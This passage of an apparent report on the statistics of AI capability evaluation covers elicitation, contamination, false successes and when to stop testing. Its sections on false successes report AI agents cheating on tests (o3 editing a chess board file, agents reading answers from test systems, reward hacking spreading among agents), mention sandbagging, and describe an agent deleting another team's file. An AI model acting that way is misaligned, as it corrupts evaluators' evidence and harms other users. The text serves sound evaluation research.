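Better elicitation also makes each failure more informative. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for an expert campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about the same reduction as 4,400 harmless responses would give when the higher harm rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. The whole campaign counts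 as one trial, even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last response.

### How much elicitation changes results

Refusals alone can make e large. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten per model at each task. One model failed to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were variants of a refusal, usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times across its 710 attempts. A scoring program would have recorded these attempts as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks the model hadn't attempted. Other models gave up more gradually, declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. The newest model from each of the two developers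 rarely gave up in this way, although one of them still triggered usage-policy warnings in 31% of its transcripts.

A model can also fail repeatedly because its token budget is too small. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a human expert would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A model given 100 million tokens for a week-long task would therefore probably fail every attempt, whatever its skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's two older cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI also found that newer models gain more from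 large budgets than older ones. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed to make models comparable will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

Scaffolds also matter, but much more for some models than others. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, three times each. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gap there was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model, depended on it most on these questions. The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part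 of the gap. In any case, an evaluator who used only the worst setup would have underestimated the model.

Starace cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. Gaps like this show how far a setup can shift a success rate, but they don't directly measure e, the chance that the setup hides the capability completely. They suggest that an e of 0.2 isn't too high for a new model in a setup that nobody has tuned for it.

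The gains from scaffolding may be shrinking on some tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench by almost 40% in late 2024, and that the gap had since narrowed. AISI couldn't tell whether models now needed less help or the benchmark had become too easy. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

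For this reason, METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes its results as a reasonable lower bound. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) recommends raising settings such as the number of attempts until performance stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped.

How far a model gets before failing helps to show what the failure means. When Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the failure was very weak evidence about its skill at attacking industrial systems. The newer version that completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts may have been more capable, but a model with a fixed success rate of 15% would fail all ten attempts 20% of the time and succeed in at least three of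 ten 18% of the time. AISI also plots the average number of steps that models complete on The Last Ones, which can show improvement while the success rate is still zero.

When a model fails every task at one level of difficulty, its results on easier tasks can still inform a prior. In September 2026, Irregular reported that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra had solved any of the "Elite" challenges in its hardest suite. But the success rate on "Hard" challenges, one level down, rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator setting a prior for the next model's success rate on Elite challenges should consider that rise as well as the failures on Elite challenges.

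A model might also fail on purpose. AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but by 2025 it had seen no evidence of a model doing so unprompted. Repeating the test wouldn't expose this behaviour, since the model would underperform in every trial. A positive control wouldn't expose it either if the reference model never deliberately underperforms.

### The older argument from software testing

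Engineers met the same problem decades ago, when regulators had to decide whether software was safe enough to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. The event they feared was a software failure, so a long test without one corresponds to an AI evaluation without a success. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the evaluator starts with no useful prior, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

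t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Civil aircraft systems had to average less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show by testing alone that a program had an even chance of lasting that long, engineers would have had to run it without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

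With a uniform prior on an AI model's success rate, the chance that the next m attempts all fail after n straight failures is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). After ten straight failures, there is an even chance of at least one success in the next 11 attempts. After 300, there is a 91% chance of at least one success if users make 3,000 similar attempts.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who is very confident in such software after a feasible test must have been nearly as confident before it. They looked for other evidence that could justify that confidence and found most of it weak. For example, if a development method has worked all n times it was used, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work next time. By the same formula, if five earlier models all lacked a capability, the probability that the sixth lacks it is 86%. Even that is optimistic, because the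 formula assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five.

They also described *assumption coverage*, the probability that the assumptions behind a safety argument hold. A cautious engineer treats the system as failing whenever an assumption is false, so confidence in the argument can't exceed confidence in its assumptions. In an AI evaluation, e limits confidence in the conclusion in much the same way.

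*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for experts who can state only one belief about a failure rate. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a program fails on less than 0.05% of demands. Many priors fit that belief, and the method, now known as *conservative Bayesian inference*, uses the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Before any testing, this prior puts 99% probability on a failure rate of 0.05% and 1% on certain failure, for an expected rate of 1.05%. One demand without a failure rules out certain failure, so the method then uses a prior that puts the remaining 1% on a lower rate. After 50 demands without a failure, the expected rate is at most 0.057%.

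The worst case never falls below 0.05%, even after a million demands, because the expert's stated beliefs allow a prior that gives no probability to lower rates. To claim a lower rate, the expert has to give some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. If that probability is 90%, the worst case after 50 demands is 0.012%. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend such a belief for a very simple program with formal proofs of correctness. It is much harder to defend for a large language model, which nobody can verify in that way.

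The method suits an evaluator who is 90% sure that a model solves less than 1% of a class of tasks but can't be more specific about the success rate. The worst-case expected success rate is 10.9% before testing, 1.4% after ten failures and 1.04% after 100. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first few failures, because they rule out a success rate far above 1%.

These figures assume, as Bishop and colleagues do, that the tests represent real use and that the scoring is perfect. Adding a 20% chance that the setup hides the capability raises the worst case after ten failures from 1.4% to about 3.3%. After 100 failures it rises further, to about 5.3%, because the worst-case prior allows no success rate below 1%. A sound setup would probably have produced a success within 100 trials, so the failures become evidence that the setup is broken.

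## Contaminated questions and other false successes

A faulty setup can make a capable model fail every trial. The opposite error is a *false success*, a trial scored as a success even though the model didn't use the capability being tested. The model may have guessed, found a published solution during the test, or tampered with the scoring program. It may also have seen the question or its answer in training, which is known as *contamination*.

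### A bias that more trials can't remove

Suppose a model's true success rate on a class of tasks is 50%. A fifth of the benchmark's items leaked into its training data, and it solves 95% of those. Its expected score is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%.

With a true rate p, a leaked share c and a success rate q on leaked items, the bias is c(q − p), or 9 points here. The bias doesn't depend on the number of trials, but the standard error, √(0.59 × 0.41/n) for n independent items, falls to 9 points at about 30 items. Beyond that, the bias is the larger error. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval would typically run from 56% to 62%, so the evaluator would be confident in an estimate that is about 9 points too high.

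A test of 31 clean items has a typical error of 9 points, so even unlimited trials on the contaminated benchmark are no more accurate than 31 clean trials. If only 5% of the items had leaked, the bias would be 2.25 points, and unlimited trials would be about as accurate as 490 clean ones.

Contamination inflates the scores of weak models most. If the model in the running example has a true rate of 10% and each task has a 20% chance of having leaked, its expected score is 27%. It would solve at least three of ten tasks 53% of the time, compared with 7% if none had leaked. An evaluator who thinks that much leakage is plausible should barely raise their estimate of its true rate after three successes.

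Contamination also distorts comparisons between models. If two models with true success rates of 10% and 50% have both seen the same fifth of the items, they score 27% and 59%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. If only the weaker model has seen them, the gap shrinks to 23 points.

### How often models solve items they have seen

The 95% figure is realistic for some benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on general data plus a few leaked benchmark items, each repeated three times. The model then correctly answered 98% of the leaked items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 29% for a copy trained without them. On MMLU the figures were 89% and 45%.

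The leak also raised scores on TruthfulQA questions that the model hadn't seen, from 27% to 86%. On MMLU, scores on unseen questions rose only from 41% to 48%. An evaluator therefore can't always assume that the unleaked part of a benchmark still gives a fair estimate.

Contamination seems to raise scores less on harder problems. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from a stronger model, with and without half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks. Including those questions raised the average score by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%. A different model gained 7.4 points. If only the leaked half improved, the first model's success rate on it rose by about 18 points, to roughly 56%. That is far below 95%, perhaps because a long mathematical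 solution is harder to memorise than the answer to a multiple-choice question.

### Test questions in four base models

Those experiments leaked items on purpose. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in four public *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt.

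Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their reference solutions, including a typo, "examble". It also reproduced 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked items. ERNIE fell from first place to last. Their published figures also make it possible to calculate roughly what happens if the evaluator leaves the leaked items out instead:

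| Base model | Original average | No credit for leaked items | Leaked items left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 78 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84 |

ERNIE's fall of almost 17 points therefore comes mostly from treating every leaked item as one it couldn't have solved. On GSM8K it scores 17% when leaked problems get no credit, but it solved about 86% of the problems for which the researchers found no leak. On GPQA's science questions, leaving out the leaked items gives a plausible score. ERNIE solved about 76% of the leaked questions and 50% of the rest, and the second figure is close to the other three models' scores on the whole set, which were between 48% and 51%.

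The scores in the right-hand column are probably too high, however, because the study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options or context, and the reference answer, with no differences except in case and spacing. Matching on the question alone raises the leaked share of GPQA from 35% to 45% and lowers ERNIE's no-credit average to 60.9. A model may also have memorised items that it didn't recite. Only six HumanEval problems remain, too few to draw any conclusion from.

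The matching rule can also flag questions that were not leaked. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model can write the second sentence after seeing the first. The rule counted 13% to 14% of that benchmark as leaked for all four models, and these false matches account for more than a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lost.

Qin and colleagues also looked for leaks in finished agents, repeating an earlier study of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model output all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When it solved tasks normally, its output included hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge classified these cases, so individual classifications may be wrong.

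### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

One benchmark can produce both false successes and false failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software-repair tasks on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and the reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

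In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if they were all impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and part of that rise may have come from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that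 had introduced it.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns to look for contamination more widely. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks had leaked, so an evaluator can't subtract the bias from a score.

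The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. This selection was good for finding tests that reject correct answers, but poor for finding tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass those tests.

### What one success is worth

To include false successes in an update, let h be the probability that a capable model succeeds honestly, and f the probability of a false success in any trial that doesn't succeed honestly. An incapable model can only succeed falsely. The likelihood ratio of one success is then

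(h + (1 − h)f) / f = h/f + 1 − h.

For a failure the ratio is 1 − h, whatever the value of f. If h is 30% and the evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable, the results are:

| False-success rate (f) | Likelihood ratio of one success | Probability after one success | Probability after 3 of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 301 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 31 | 77% | 99.6% |
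| 5% | 6.7 | 43% | 73% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 13% | 2% |

With a false-success rate of 20%, three successes in ten trials slightly *lower* the probability that the model is capable. An incapable model would average two successes and a capable one 4.4, so three is closer to the incapable model's average.

If a success is certainly genuine, f is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite, so a single success proves the capability, but only in the sense that the model's success rate is above zero. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing alone makes f about 25%, so one correct answer is very weak evidence. A long attack on a computer network is almost impossible to complete by luck, but a model may still find a shortcut.

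The research group Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. Anyone who only counted its wins would have wrongly concluded that it could beat Stockfish at chess. The wins were instead evidence that o3 could find and edit the file that stored the board.

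Reading what the model did can often strengthen the evidence with less effort than running more trials. Suppose f is 20% and a reviewer catches 95% of false successes without rejecting any genuine ones. A success that passes the review then has a likelihood ratio of 31 instead of 2.2. Moving the odds as far without review would take more than four successes.

More successes provide only limited evidence of capability if a single flaw could explain them all. If there is a 5% chance that a loophole lets even an incapable model pass every trial, no number of successes can multiply the odds of capability by more than 20.

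### How often agents cheat

False-success rates of 20% do occur. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 hacking challenges, with internet access. A language model, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers then checked every attempt for cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from a file in the test system. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 78 of their 210 passes involved it. The pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes.

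The researchers repeated the test with an instruction not to cheat, and again with a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. Dividing the cheated passes by all the attempts that weren't honest successes gives an estimate of f:

| Instruction | Honest passes | Cheated passes | Estimated f | Likelihood ratio of one success (h = 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 132 | 78 | 21% | 2.1 |
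| Not to cheat | 174 | 30 | 10% | 3.8 |
| Warning of automatic failure | 174 | 11 | 3.3% | 9.8 |

A few sentences in the prompt therefore made a success more than four times as informative. The results also showed that models had cheated on tasks they could solve. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 honest passes and 11 cheated ones with no instruction, but 20 honest passes and no cheated ones when told not to cheat. Counting only its honest passes in the original test would have put its success rate at 35%, well below the 87% it reached when told not to cheat.

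Earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition of cheating, and some of the earlier tests may have included instructions not to cheat.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows what one success would be worth if f equalled the cheating rate:

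| Model | Cheating rate | Likelihood ratio of one success (h = 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.2 |

The same score can therefore be strong evidence about one model and almost worthless for another. But an evaluator shouldn't copy these rates into an update without adjusting them, because Gray Swan also counts overstepping a boundary as cheating, and that wouldn't necessarily produce a false success in a capability test. In one run, for example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was using.

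Cheating rates also depend on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty, 33% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a cheat that had been accepted. Agents that share a record can therefore spread a shortcut to one another, in which case their successes are not independent.

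The UK's AISI has found attempted cheating in every model it has checked for it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports, for example, rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. Many of these attempts may have failed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls the detected rates lower bounds, because its automatic monitor can miss cases. Asking the models about their cheating wasn't reliable either, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

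### How the remedies for contamination fail

The worked example, with a true rate of 50% and a fifth of the items leaked, shows how differently the possible corrections behave:

| Remedy | Expected estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59% |
| No credit for leaked items | 40% |
| Leaving out leaked items, if the evaluator finds them all | 50% |
| Leaving out leaked items, if the evaluator finds half | 55% |
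| Rewording the items, if memorised answers still work | 59% |
| Altering the answers, if the model keeps giving the old ones | 40% |
| Fresh items of equal difficulty | 50% |

Giving no credit for leaked items turns an overestimate into an underestimate, because the model could have solved half of them without the leak. The result is a useful lower bound if the evaluator has found nearly all the leaks.

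Leaving out contaminated items removes the bias only if the detection test finds them. Most tests look for signs that a model was trained on an item, such as an unusually high probability for its answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often each of ten such tests ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. After contaminated fine-tuning, the best test was right 89% of the time and several simpler ones about 75%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean data lowered a typical simple test to 61%, and longer training brought it close to 50%, but most of the inflation in the benchmark scores remained. When the researchers contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, nearly all the tests were close to 50%.

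Detection methods can also disagree widely. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked the same 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search found substantial parts of the question together with the answer for 13.8% of the questions. A second test, which hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill it in, flagged 72.5% on average. The lower figure excludes leaks that a search engine doesn't show, and the higher one is probably inflated because a model can often guess a missing word from its context.

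Rewording the questions may not remove the effect of memorisation. Chai and colleagues' contaminated model still answered 97% of reworded TruthfulQA questions correctly. Rewording can also make questions easier or harder. In Reddy M and Karmakar's test of about 100 questions, paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of six models by 5 points but raised GPT-4o's by 9.

Changing what counts as a correct answer is a stronger test. MaxxBench does this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In Qin and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The method can also underestimate a contaminated model's capability. The earlier study of Kimi K3.1 found that the model kept applying a memorised rule after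 the researchers had edited the task to contradict that rule, so it could fail a task it would have solved without the memory.

Other methods keep the questions unchanged but alter how the model generates answers, to suppress memorised ones. One such method, TED, discards answers that look memorised. In Chai and colleagues' tests, it lowered the contaminated model's score on leaked TruthfulQA items from 98% to 54%, still well above the clean model's 29%. On leaked MMLU items it overcorrected, lowering the score from 89% to 22% when the clean model scored 45%. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that such errors can cancel out. If a method leaves half the questions too easy and makes the other half too hard by the same amount, the average is correct even though no question has the right success rate. Researchers can check for this if they have a clean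 copy of the model, but evaluators of commercial models almost never do.

Fresh items are the most direct remedy, and a few dozen are enough in the worked example. But they are expensive, and they may be harder or easier than the originals, which may be true of the rebuilt ExploitBench. Hou and colleagues note that fresh items can also leak once published. Gray Swan keeps its items private to slow leakage, but outsiders can't check private tests for the kinds of flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Fresh items also don't prevent an agent from reading the answer out of the test system.

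An evaluator who can't get fresh items can put a prior on the leaked share. The true rate that corresponds to a score s is

p = (s − cq) / (1 − c).

Chai and colleagues cite estimates of leaked shares from 1% to 45% across six benchmarks, so suppose the evaluator considers any share from 0 to 40% equally likely. If q is 95%, a score of 59% then implies a true rate between 35% and 59%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. This result depends heavily on the range and on q, which the evaluator must also guess. With the same score and q, the leaked share can't be above 62%, because the expected score would then exceed 59% even if the model solved none of the other items.

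More trials on the old benchmark wouldn't reduce that 7-point standard deviation. About 50 fresh items would provide as much information as the entire old benchmark, and combining the two would reduce the standard deviation to about 5 points.

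## When to stop testing and act on the result

Long agent tasks finish one at a time, so an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. Stopping early can save a lot of money, but it makes the usual significance tests unreliable, because their error rates assume the number of trials was fixed in advance.

### Checking results as they arrive

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model beats the 10% success rate expected from earlier models. If the evaluator fixes the number of tasks at 20, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the 10% rate when the model solves five or more. A model with a true rate of 10% solves that many 4.3% of the time.

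Now suppose the evaluator calculates the p-value after every task and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. Two successes in the first three tasks are enough to stop, as are three in the first eight or four in the first 14. The chance of a false alarm within 20 tasks rises to 9.1%. It keeps rising with more tasks, and an evaluator with no limit on tasks would eventually reject a success rate of 10% even if it were correct.

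*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships its agent when the number looks good enough. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. Under it, ordinary 95% confidence intervals can lose their stated coverage, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

One remedy is to plan the checks and make each one stricter. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level give a false alarm about 14% of the time. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method brings this back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at every check. The test often stops early, but if it doesn't, it needs about 23% more trials than a fixed-length test with the same 80% power.

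Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to stored results for 206 vision-language models. Stopping when the 95% interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the work of running the full benchmark. They list other reasons to stop, such as being confident that a model is above or below a set threshold. Savings are smaller for close comparisons, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that comparing two models with similar scores may take almost the whole benchmark. Pocock's method doesn't suit an evaluator with only ten agent runs, because it relies on the normal approximation, and Arviv and colleagues started each test with 600 examples.

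### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that can be used from the first trial. It compares two hypotheses, here success rates of 30% and 10%, and updates their likelihood ratio after every result. The tester stops when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit.

The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept. Let α be the chance of choosing 30% when the rate is 10%, and β the chance of choosing 10% when it is 30%. Every series of results that ends at an upper limit A is at least A times as probable under 30% as under 10%. Adding up the probabilities of these series gives 1 − β ≥ A × α, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same argument for the lower limit gives β/(1 − α). With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

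Each success multiplies the ratio by 3 and each failure multiplies it by 7/9, so mixed results take longer to reach either threshold. Three successes in a row bring the ratio to 27 and end the test in favour of 30%. Twelve failures in a row bring it to 0.049, just below 1/19, and end the test in favour of 10%.

A fixed test needs 41 trials to keep both error rates at or below 5%. Wald's test takes about 20 trials on average if the true rate is 30% and about 25 if it is 10%. Its error rates are also slightly lower than planned, at roughly 3% and 4.5%, because the likelihood ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. But nobody knows the test's length in advance, and if the true rate is 10%, about one test in nine runs past 41 trials.

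The test also has to choose one of its two rates even if neither is right. If the true rate is 20%, the test takes about 35 trials on average and picks 30% a little more than half the time. An evaluator who cares about rates in between should estimate the rate instead.

Wald's limits don't depend on the prior. If an evaluator gave the 30% rate a 10% probability before testing, three straight successes should raise that probability to only 75%, even though the test has already ended in favour of the 30% rate.

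### Tests that stay valid at any time

Wald's test still requires the tester to follow its stopping rule. In practice, a budget may run out, or a manager may pay for more trials because the first ones looked promising. *E-values* allow for these changes of plan. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. The likelihood ratio of 30% to 10% is a bet of this kind, since each success triples the gambler's money and each failure leaves seven ninths of it. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

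0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so no choice of when to stop makes a profit on average. By a theorem called *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can look after every trial, stop for any reason, start again later, and reject 10% at the 5% level if the money reaches $20. The same bet also works against the broader hypothesis that the rate is 10% or less, because lower rates make it lose money on average.

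Chugg and colleagues describe a medical trial in which 50 patients give a p-value of 0.10, and an encouraged boss pays for 30 more. The usual ways of combining p-values no longer work, because the researchers would not have collected the second batch if the first had looked worse. They can still multiply e-values from independent batches. If a model solves 3 of 10 tasks, the bet stands at $4.65. If the evaluator then gets money for ten more tasks and the model again solves three, the bet grows by the same factor to $21.60, which is enough to reject a 10% success rate.

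An evaluator with no particular alternative in mind can spread the bet over every success rate from 0 to 100%, but the bet then grows more slowly. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, the spread bet passes $20 at 9 successes in 30 trials, compared with 6 in 20 for a bet on exactly 30%.

Always-valid intervals are also wider than intervals designed for a fixed number of trials. They form a *confidence sequence*, a series with one interval after each trial. In 95% of studies, every interval in the series contains the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar construct theirs by betting against every possible rate and keeping the rates that the bets haven't yet rejected. With the evenly spread bet, the interval after 3 successes in 10 trials runs from about 4% to 73%, compared with 11% to 60% for the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is the better choice for an evaluator who knows there will be exactly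 ten trials.

These guarantees cover only the choice of when to stop. The bet is fair only if the chance of success is at most 10% *given all the results so far*. Repeated runs of one item can break that condition, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* points out for dependent outcomes in general. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. If an evaluator picks one task at random and repeats it, there is a 10% chance that every trial succeeds. The bet then reaches $27 after three trials, so the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates upper bounds on an agent's chance of completing a multi-step task, similarly warns that the main risk of its certificates is that people will treat them as unconditional claims of safety.

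### Whether a posterior depends on the stopping rule

Suppose two evaluators each see a model solve three of nine tasks, with a failure on the last. The first had planned to run nine tasks, so the one-sided p-value against a 10% success rate is 5.3%. The second had planned to stop at the sixth failure, which gives a p-value of 3.8%. They have the same results in the same order, but only the second can reject that rate at the 5% level.

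Many Bayesians consider this absurd. The probability of this exact series of results is p³(1 − p)⁶ under either plan, so anyone who starts with a Beta(2,18) prior ends with Beta(5,24). Once the results are in, the reason for stopping has no effect on the posterior. This is called the *stopping rule principle*.

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to argue that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. Each simulated study stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in favor of either hypothesis. Among studies that ended at given odds, the two hypotheses were true in about that ratio.

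De Heide and Grünwald replied in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017) that this works only if the true values come from the prior, as they did in Rouder's simulations. Many Bayesians use standard priors for convenience, without believing them. One popular prior for a success rate makes extreme rates far more probable than rates near 50%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under it, and most refused. The formula for that prior also depends on the stopping rule, so the posterior does too.

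The dispute matters for evaluators because stopping early makes a poor prior more harmful. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior stops as soon as they are 95% sure that a model's success rate exceeds 20%. If the first trial succeeds, the posterior is Beta(2,1), which gives a probability of 96%, so the evaluator stops. If the model's true rate is 10%, the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it exceeds 20% after the first trial 10% of the time, and within 20 trials about 12% of the time. Waiting for all 20 results would reduce this error to about 0.2%. An evaluator with the Beta(2,18) prior would not have stopped after one success.

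*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, which holds for any prior fixed in advance. The second is that stated probabilities match how often hypotheses are true, which is useful only if the prior is realistic. The third is that false-alarm rates stay low, which holds only for some tests, including any Bayes factor whose null hypothesis is a single exact rate. An evaluator who stops early on Bayesian grounds should therefore check whether a different reasonable prior would also have justified stopping.

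*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software published by the UK's AISI that relies on the stopping rule principle. The software stops testing when the 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide, or when further trials have almost stopped narrowing it. In nine test cases of about 200 items with ten runs each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, with an average difference of 0.6 points from the full result.

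Some of that saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the tenth run of an item usually adds little. In a separate simulation, intervals from the program's model for pass-or-fail tasks contained the true value only about 80% of the time, instead of the expected 94%. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample and not to a flaw in the statistical model, but it means that a narrow interval may still miss the true value. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times its actual width. This precaution is sensible for dangerous capabilities, where a single success may matter, but none of the nine main cases had a rate low enough to trigger it.

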